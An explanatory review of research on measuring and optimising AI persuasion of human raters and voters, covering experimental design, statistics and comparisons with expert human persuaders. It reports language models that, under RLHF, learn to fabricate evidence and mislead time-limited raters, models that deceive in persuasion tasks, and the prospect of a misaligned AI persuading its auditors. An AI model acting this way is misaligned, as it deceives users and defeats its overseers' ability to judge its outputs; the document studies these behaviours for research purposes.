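# How AI persuasion of human evaluators and voters is measured, optimised and modelled

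## Persuaders, raters and voters: the common problem

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word (strictly, a fragment of a word) and adding it to the text. ChatGPT and its rivals are language models that have been given further training. Researchers have studied how well these systems persuade two groups, raters and voters, mostly in separate literatures. Raters judge a model's outputs, either to test the model or to supply data for its training. Voters are members of the public whose political opinions a campaign, a company or a government might want to change.

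### A rater and a voter

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Raters saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

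One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The right answer was that the publications could improve overall. The model instead chose the option that publishers would end up with more money. It supported this with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named economists and a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. It is also irrelevant, because a gain to the national economy does not show that publishers would have more money. The rater still agreed with the model, giving the statistics as a reason. Before the training that Wen and colleagues were studying, the same model had chosen the same wrong option but defended it with a muddled paragraph about subscription money, so in this instance training improved the argument without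 correcting the answer.

The voter's case looks more innocent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked adults in the UK how far they agreed with statements on a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of them then typed back and forth with a language model that had instructions to win them over to a fixed stance. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, after which the participants marked the scale again, and on average they had moved towards the model's stance. In a later series of experiments with somewhat longer chats, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that 48% of the people who began by opposing a stance supported it after talking to an AI. (That figure is not a measure of the AI's effect, because some people drift across the midpoint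 of a scale without any persuasion. And the participants were marking a survey, not a ballot.)

### What the two cases share

In both cases a persuader produces text, an audience reads it and perhaps replies, and the audience ends up with a judgement. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write this down as a game between a sender and a receiver, loosely following a 2011 model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Let $\omega^*$ be the conclusion that the persuader wants, and let $\mu_t$, a number between 0 and 1, be the audience's belief in that conclusion after $t$ messages. After $T$ messages the persuader's success is

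$$J = \mu_T - \mu_0.$$

The conclusion $\omega^*$ is whatever the persuader wants. $J$ has no term for whether $\omega^*$ is true, so $J$ has the same value whether the audience was informed or misled.

To tell these apart takes one more quantity. Write $\hat\mu$ for the belief that the same person would reach with ample time and a fair spread of evidence. Then

$$J = (\hat\mu - \mu_0) + (\mu_T - \hat\mu).$$

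The difference $\hat\mu - \mu_0$ is what the person could have learned from the question itself, and $\mu_T - \hat\mu$ is how far the persuader has moved the person away from that point. Suppose a rater starts undecided, at 0.5, and ends certain of the wrong answer, at 1, while an unhurried reader would put it at 0. Then $J$ is 0.5, but the rater's error is 1, because the argument both prevented a move of 0.5 towards the right answer and caused a move of 0.5 towards the wrong one. Now suppose a voter goes from 0.30 to 0.45 after a chat. The chat was a good short cut if careful study would also have led to 0.45, but if careful study would have led to 0.20, the chat moved the voter in the wrong direction and left an error of 0.25. An experiment that records only the voter's positions before and after the chat gives the same result in both cases.

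For political questions, the usual account of $\hat\mu$ is an ideal of deliberation. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes it as a process in which policymakers and voters weigh reliable information about many positions and yield only to the better argument. A chat with a one-sided persuader, by design, doesn't present many positions. This removes one of the usual reasons to trust the voter's new opinion, though that opinion may still be right.

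### How approval gets into a model

A language model is first trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue any document but makes a poor assistant. Developers shape how it behaves with further training, called post-training. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used this method with about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round.

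Imitation needs good examples, and it is usually easier to judge a reply than to write one. So developers also collect judgements, for example by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. A model produces far too many replies during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. It takes a request and a reply and returns a score.

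In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. This cycle repeats. For one of their runs, Wen and colleagues used a reward model built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a request, see two models' outputs and say which is better.

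Best-of-k selection uses a reward model without changing the language model at all. For a request $x$ the model drafts $k$ replies, the reward model $r$ scores them, and the person sees only the winner:

$$y = \arg\max_{i \le k} \, r(x, y_i).$$

Hackenburg's team did this at every turn of the conversation in 2025, with at least 12 drafts in one study and 20 in another. Their reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o they trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations, predicted how far each draft would shift the person's opinion. Selection achieves more when the drafts differ more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so extra drafts soon add little. If the drafts are nearly alike, the standard deviation is small, and so is the gain from selection. The team suspects that this is why selection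 did less for commercial models, whose replies tend to be more uniform, than for open ones.

A reward model can therefore stand in for a rater's approval or a voter's change of mind, by much the same method, but it can't correct for the errors of the people it imitates. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human with limited time judges it correct, and the score the model receives in training. If hurried people give too much credit to confident prose with numbers in it, a reward model that predicts their judgements well will do the same, and training against its scores will produce more of that prose. Wen and colleagues found that raters did accept more wrong answers after a model was trained this way.

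### Where raters and voters differ

Once a rater's judgement enters the training data, it affects the model's replies to other people, and a mistake that many raters share becomes part of the model's behaviour. A voter's judgement does not affect the model unless somebody records it for training, as Hackenburg's team did. But a vote counts directly towards the election result, even if the voter would have changed it after studying the issues.

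Raters also tend to work on questions with an answer key. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, the key came from three to five people who had no time limit. The "truth" in that experiment was therefore itself a human judgement, made with more time, and so the answer key is a direct estimate of $\hat\mu$. The passages run to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, but the raters had three minutes. There is no comparable key for whether taxes should rise. Researchers can check a persuader's factual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for 466,769 of them in 2025, but this doesn't establish whether the conclusion is fair, because a persuader can reach a lopsided conclusion using only true claims or a fair one despite a few false ones.

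The cases also differ in intent. The developers of Wen's model rewarded it for approval, which led it to produce misleading arguments, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. In the voter experiments, the models were instructed to persuade, sometimes with the participants' knowledge. Nature Asia reported that participants in experiments by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves it unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

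These differences are not absolute. People on Chatbot Arena vote on whatever they like, including matters of taste and opinion, so they are raters with no answer key. Wen and colleagues note that this sort of feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an AI system with aims its developers did not intend could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Those auditors would be raters facing a persuader that has been shown to work on voters.

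### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most of this research uses "persuasion" for both honest and dishonest influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to worsen the person's decision. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

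El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach. Explaining the proven health benefits of exercise is rational persuasion, while shaming the client about their body is manipulation, even if the coach says nothing false. A coach may well do both in one session, and they acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

Wei and colleagues studied deception by having language models play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. The juror was also a language model, so the results are about machines persuading a machine, though the notation above applies equally to people. In one case, Francis Smith was tried in 1804 for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. One claim that Wei and colleagues extracted as fabricated was that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night in question. They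 count such a claim as deception if the model can recognise that the evidence does not support it but presents it anyway, and as hallucination if the model fails to recognise this. They tested for this by asking the model whether the claim was true, and found both deception and hallucination. As training for persuasion went on, the fabrications became more blatant and the models became worse at identifying them.

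This definition of deception is stricter than some others. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues (2023), who define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. By that definition, a model that training has pushed into fabricating statistics for raters is deceptive even if it could not have known better, whereas Wei's definition requires testing whether it could have. The rater is misled in either case, and Wei and colleagues found that better detection alone did not reliably make the persuasion more honest, although a model that can spot its own inventions could presumably learn to leave them out.

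Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is either. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery and pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. For instance, a popular criterion is that the influence is hidden, but a guilt trip can be obvious to its target. Some writers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. The entry also notes that someone can manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to include. This matters for chatbots because the instruction that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. If a chatbot gave only true facts from one side, each sentence would pass as rational persuasion, but the voter could still end up well away from $\hat\mu$.

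Measuring a change in belief does not show how much of it came from manipulation and how much from honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. It calls the latter "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. In its studies of 10,101 people, how often the tactics appeared did not consistently predict how much people changed.

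### Size, causes and limits

That last result shows the risk of using evidence about one question to answer another. Measuring a persuasive effect, finding what raises it and finding what limits it require different kinds of evidence. Researchers measure the size of an effect by comparing people who encountered the persuader with similar people who did not. To learn what raises it, they have to vary one feature of the persuader at random, such as its instructions or its post-training. A feature that produces a striking increase may still leave the total effect small.

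Limits on persuasion are harder to study, because a good experiment removes many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues list the cost of ever larger models and possible psychological limits on how much anyone's views will change. They think attention may be the most important constraint, because it is unclear how many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey. Attention doesn't protect raters in the same way, since reading the output is their job. Their protection is their ability to check the output, which depends on time, tools and access to the source.

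## How a persuasive effect is measured

Researchers cannot observe what a person who had a conversation would have thought without it, so they estimate this from people who did not have the conversation. They assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups are alike on average. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with human experts, illustrate the usual steps.

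A participant goes online and rates a policy stance on three questions, each from 0 to 100. The average of the three is the prior attitude. The software then randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with a chatbot about a neutral topic. The participant and the partner exchange two to ten rounds of messages, and nobody tells the participant whether the partner is human. The participant then answers the same three questions. The persuasive effect is the average later attitude in the persuasion group minus the average in the control group.

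Studies include a control group because people's answers change even without persuasion. Someone who hastily clicked 95 the first time will tend to click something lower the second time (regression to the mean), and being asked twice can make people reconsider. Both effects also occur in the control group, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), for example, a control participant might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid and then discuss whether dogs are better than cats.

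The meaning of an effect also depends on what the control group does. In the 77,000-person study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further than a 200-word message from the same model, an advantage of 41%. This implies that the conversation had an effect of about 10 pp compared with no persuasion, but about 3 pp compared with the message. In the Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. These experiments therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and their effects are not comparable with effects measured against small talk.

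Random assignment also works only if people stay to the end. If a pushy persuader annoys some participants into leaving, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the expert comparison, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg's team recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive than the humans.

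### Adjusting for prior attitude

Let $Y_i$ be person $i$'s later attitude and $X_i$ the prior attitude, and let $D_i$ be 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. The standard analysis fits

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta X_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\tau$ is the average persuasive effect and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the prior attitude and the group don't explain. Fitting this by least squares gives

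$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \hat\beta\,(\bar X_1 - \bar X_0),$$

with bars for group averages. Suppose the persuasion group goes from 48 to 58 on average, the control group goes from 50 to 51, and $\hat\beta$ is 0.8. The raw difference at the end is 7 pp, but the persuasion group happened to start 2 points lower, so the adjusted effect is 7 + 1.6 = 8.6 pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues add terms for the policy issue and for how many conversations the participant has already had, along with a separate baseline for each persuader and participant. This matters when the persuaders are human, because a hundred conversations with one debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than one conversation with each of a hundred debaters.

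Randomisation already makes the groups alike on average, so adjusting for prior attitude mainly improves precision, because prior attitude explains much of the variation in later attitude. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, and prior and later attitudes correlate at 0.75, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of $30\sqrt{1-0.75^2}$, or about 20 points.

### How many people it takes

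Let $\sigma$ be that leftover standard deviation and $\delta$ the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance (80% power) of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. With $\sigma = 20$ and $\delta = 1$ pp, $n$ is about 6,300 per group. Without the adjustment $\sigma$ would be 30 and the number about 14,100.

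Detecting an effect of 10 pp takes only about 63 people per group, because $n$ is inversely proportional to the square of $\delta$. A small experiment can therefore show that a chatbot persuades, but finding out which of two prompts persuades better takes thousands of people per prompt if their effects differ by about 1 pp. Moore and colleagues had 32 people in their main text condition, which is enough to detect an effect of about 14 pp with a control group of equal size and the same $\sigma$.

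The average shift in belief can also be unlike almost any individual's shift. Moore's team asked people for their belief after every message from the AI, and sorted 84 of the records into two clusters by their pattern over time. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, with an average final shift of 0.039. The 40 in the other shifted by 0.437, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back. Measuring belief only before and after the conversation would have blended the two clusters into one moderate effect.

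### Ratings, attitudes and votes

The easiest outcome to collect is people's rating of how convincing a message is. In health studies covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated vaccination messages by GPT-3, an early language model, above official American ones. But a reader can rate a message highly without changing their own stance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another review, describes the relationship between perceived and actual effectiveness as relatively weak. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the two are rarely correlated.

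I think of the gap as unsurprising once the two questions are side by side.

Raters judge a text, and they tend to give high marks to messages they already agree with, which can do little to change their attitudes. A message that repeats what supporters like to hear could therefore get higher ratings than one that gives opponents a fact they didn't know, even if the second message changes the average attitude more. Raters also cannot check what they would have believed without the message.

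Labels show how the two measures can part. In a study of messages against vaping, people gave AI-written texts slightly lower ratings when a label identified them as AI-generated. Chen's team had a chatbot argue for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at American state colleges, and had it introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. The difference in attitude change was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. (The topics and formats differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

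Attitude change is easy to misread if the unit is unclear. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot raised an index of support for immigrants by 0.363 points on the five-point scale. Measured as a share of people, support for the college policy rose by about 13 percentage points. This differs from a 13-point move on a scale from 0 to 100, because a small move across the midpoint is enough to turn an opponent into a supporter.

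Vote intention, the candidate or party that people say they would choose, is closer to an election result than attitudes are, which can shift a good deal without changing anyone's choice of candidate. Because ballots are secret, researchers cannot check whether each person voted as they said they would.

To measure persistence, researchers ask the same people again later. Chen's team found an effect of 0.206 points after five weeks, or 57% of the original. In the 77,000-person study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the expert comparison, which has the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. These figures come from different issues and models, so they can't be read as one effect fading over time. They also depend on who answers the follow-up, and about a third of Chen's participants did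 not.

### Petitions and donations

People's actions are harder to measure than their stated opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI either tried to get them to sign, without revealing this aim, or discussed a neutral topic. To be counted as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

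The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus they had earned, or 8p on average. They made slightly more clicks in a dull task that raised money for it, but this result was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

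The team then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second experiment had eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

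But these correlations are very imprecise because there are so few versions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. Chance error in each version's measured effect also pulls a correlation towards zero. The evidence about particular strategies is firmer. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes in the second experiment, but it was the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies did best for signatures, at 23.7 points.

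A likely reason is that the two effects come from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition and needed convincing, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but needed prompting to act. How much people said they had learned from the conversation fits this account, since across versions it correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with the effect on support for the petition, but at about −0.15 with the effect on signing. Some self-reports therefore track attitude change, but someone who tested only attitudes could still choose the wrong prompt for getting people to act.

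### Counting raters' mistakes

With raters there is often an answer key, and the outcome can take account of the truth. Wen and colleagues use four measures. Correctness is the share of outputs that are right, and approval is the share that raters accept. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudge in either direction. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. If $c$ is correctness, $h$ the share of right outputs that raters accept and $f$ the false positive rate, then

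$$\text{approval} = ch + (1-c)f, \qquad \text{error} = c(1-h) + (1-c)f.$$

Approval can therefore rise because raters recognise more right answers, which raises $h$, or because they accept more wrong ones, which raises $f$. The table gives an invented example with 100 outputs from a model before training and 100 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 50 | 50 |
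| Right outputs that raters accept | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs that raters accept | 20 | 32 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 55% | 72% |
| Evaluation error rate | 35% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

Approval rises by 17 percentage points with no gain in correctness. The false positive rate rises by 24 points, but the error rate rises by only 7 because raters also reject fewer correct outputs. Wen's team saw a similar gap in one of their real comparisons, where the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%.

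The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, because otherwise the two sets of wrong answers could differ in how easy they were to catch. Raters didn't know which version had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence in steps from 0% to 100%, and only a rating above 50% counted as approval, so an undecided rater counted as rejecting the output.

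### Language models in the voter's place

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the voter instead. The persuader argues, and the simulated voter replies, then gives a rating or a vote at the end. This measures how one model's output changes in response to another's. Only a comparison with people can show whether it also predicts human reactions.

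Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares how often AI persuaders succeed with people and with a simulated voter. The lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with the persuaders, which argued against whatever view each person started with. The persuaders then discussed the same topics with OpenAI's o4-mini, which played a voter with starting opinions drawn from the human ones. They succeeded in 51% of conversations with people and 76% of those with the simulated voter.

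The gap between success rates with people and with the simulated voter varies a great deal between persuaders, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. GPT-4o succeeded with 43.5% of people and 89.5% of the time with the simulated voter, which ranked it eighth of nine models with people and second with the simulated voter. For o4-mini the two rates were almost equal, at 54.3% and 54.7%. Shanghai AI Lab sees some promise in a correction because the two sets of results follow a similar trend. The rank correlation across the nine models is about 0.5.

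The human figures are not very reliable, because the laboratory compared each person's view before and after persuasion with no control group. Persuaders always pushed people away from their starting view, and regression to the mean tends to move them in the same direction, so some of the 51% would probably have moved anyway. The laboratory also gives average shifts on its ten-point scale, 2.05 for people and 2.78 for the simulated voter, but these can't be averages that count moves in the wrong direction as negative. With one persuader, more than half of the people didn't move or moved the wrong way, which is incompatible with the reported mean of 1.83 and standard deviation of 1.42. The success rates are therefore a safer way to compare people with the simulated voter.

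Moore and colleagues compared the course of the conversation as well as its end. They had another language model score, out of 100, how human each record of a conversation and its changing beliefs looked. Records from real people averaged 80.0, and those from an ordinary language model playing the voter averaged 64.7. The ordinary model was also too easily swayed by a naive persuader. The researchers then built a simulated voter around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. It splits each message into separate claims and updates the beliefs each claim bears on before writing a reply. This simulated voter scored 81.3. The scores measure how human the records looked to a language model, which is weaker evidence than showing that the simulation predicts what particular people will believe. The choice of simulated voter also changed which persuader appeared best.

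One check listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) compares the answers of simulated people with those in three Pew opinion surveys. A model could match those answers closely and still react to an argument quite differently from a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) therefore tests reactions directly, using online debates in which the people who had asked for counterarguments marked the ones that changed their minds.

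### Developers' tests and thresholds

AI companies have used several of these methods on their own models. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that the rating relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the messages were, which could greatly overstate or understate how persuasive a model is. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to be addressed largely by rules on how people may use its products.

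Anthropic's 2024 test came closer to measuring attitude change. People rated a claim, such as that colleges should not pay salaries to student athletes, then read an argument by a human or an AI and rated the claim again. Chen's team still found problems. Repeat participants were far more common in the group that read human arguments, and Anthropic compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within each claim. If the AI arguments happened to be for claims that were easier to argue, they would look more persuasive than they were. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, set no threshold for persuasion.

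Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as a capability that can trigger extra safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues describe the tests behind the company's results for Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden aim and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same aim but told not to deceive or invent anything. The topics were public policy, finance and health. After giving their final view, participants could commit to an action in principle and then put money behind it. Results differed between topics and between the UK, the US and India, so a reassuring result in one setting is weak evidence about another. The researchers kept the stakes low because they can't ethically cause the serious harm that a safety threshold is meant to prevent.

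Shanghai AI Lab proposes a "yellow zone" for models that succeed in more than 60% of conversations, which calls for safety reviews and restrictions on use. In the tests with people, only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded this threshold, at 63.1%. With o4-mini as the voter, most of the models exceeded it, including GPT-4o, which had been well below it with people.

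## AI compared with skilled human persuaders

Whether an effect of 10 percentage points is large depends partly on what a person could achieve in the same conversation. Early studies compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, most of whom had no particular practice at persuasion. More recent studies used championship debaters and professional fundraisers.

### Lay people in debates and quizzes

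*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

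With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812/2.812. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant.

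The paper originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but that conclusion rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal data is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Much of GPT-4's lead over humans may therefore come from its general ability.

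Persuasion was hard in these debates because participants had to defend a side themselves. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards that side. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so human debaters wrote more than it did.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders by results. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, most chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A random draw decided for each question whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer.

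Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. About half of the answers argued for were right, so someone who ignored the persuader would still choose the persuader's answer about half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, Claude had nearly twice the influence of the humans (17.5 points against 9.9).

Claude was better than human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. People got 70.2% of the questions right on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. With human persuaders, the last two figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed the same human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, though the team tested it on different quiz takers.

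The humans in the quiz had a reason to try but no particular skill at persuasion. They also wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude, so Claude's lead over them is weak evidence about how AI would compare with a professional persuader.

### Championship debaters and professional canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger opposition. Between October 2025 and May 2026 the team ran four studies, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people whose views or donations were the target. The 295 human persuaders came from five groups:

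- Random lay people, whom the team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.
- Selected lay people, who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters, with experience of world championship debating.
- Coached elite debaters, who also had a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. It let them review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments.
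- Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers (the median).

Both the experts and the canvassers had good reason to try hard. The experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, did hours of structured live practice and could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers got the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

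The attitude studies covered ten British policy questions, and each stance was worded to include its main drawback. One stance, for example, favoured keeping the monarchy even though it costs the public money and nobody elects the monarch. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The median conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes.

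AI was more persuasive than all five groups. The canvassers moved people 6.9 pp further than the control conversation did, and AI moved them 5.9 pp further than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5), so the canvassers achieved a little over half of AI's effect. The coached debaters were closer, at 4.1 pp behind AI, but they still did not match it after studying what it would have said in their place.

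### Slowing the AI down

One explanation is that the debaters knew what to say but couldn't type it fast enough. To test this, Hackenburg's team assigned some participants to an AI that had to write at a debater's length and speed. The targets were 51 words per message and a randomly varied wait of about 92 seconds before each reply.

Making a model wait is easy, but the models followed the word limit only loosely. Some kept overshooting it and others undershooting. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day so that each model's average would end up at the debaters' average. Let $\bar E$ be the debaters' average message length, $\bar M_t$ the model's average up to day $t$, and $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations that the team had collected by then. The new limit was

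$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar E - p_t \bar M_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model complies from then on.

Under these limits, AI's measured lead over the coached debaters, the best-prepared humans, fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. Its advantage came from how much it could say in the time available. A debater who sends 51 words every 92 seconds writes about 33 words a minute and needs nearly 11 minutes for seven replies, whereas a language model can produce several hundred words in a few seconds.

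Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly weakened the AI's arguments and reduced how much people learned. Both ratings fell by about 11.8 pp, while ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by a little over half as much. Participants rated the slower AI as 7.5 pp more human, so seeming human does not explain the faster AI's advantage.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It may also understate how well AI can write short messages, because the debaters wrote at their natural length while the models had to meet an imposed limit. A model trained to write short messages might beat the debaters at 51 words too.

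### Counting claims

Longer messages have room for more facts. Hackenburg's team used an automated system to pick out every fact-checkable claim in the persuaders' messages and check it against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, while the AI with the length and speed limits made about 12.

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). This is consistent with the team's 2025 finding that denser conversations persuade more. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone as among the AI versions.

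The fit uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling is associated with the same gain in persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.1 pp that the AI lost under the limits, each doubling adds roughly 2.5 pp. A persuader making 37 claims would then need 74 to gain another 2.5 pp, so simply adding facts has diminishing returns.

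The team also tested whether AI still had an advantage over humans after controlling for claim density. The remaining difference was 0.9 pp when the restricted AI was excluded and 1.4 pp in the opposite direction when it was included. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

This analysis is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. Interested participants may ask more questions, which elicit more claims, and may also be more willing to change their minds. Averaging also removes most of the differences between people, so an R² of 0.89 between group averages doesn't show that claim density predicts which individuals will be persuaded. The test with length and speed limits provides stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to it, but shorter messages also contain less of everything else, such as examples and reassurance. Hackenburg and colleagues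 reasonably conclude that claim density accounts for "much of" AI's advantage.

The quiz experiment points to another possible cause. Liu and colleagues found that once they included other features of Claude's language, its greater word count no longer explained its lead, but its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" still did. They warn that such words may be a proxy for something they did not measure. Different things may also work in different settings, because a trivia question with two possible answers leaves little room for 37 claims, and a quiz taker who doesn't know the answer may just follow the more confident partner. The GPT-4 debates fit the claim-density account better, since a model restricted to one or two sentences at a time, and with no personal data, had no significant lead over lay people.

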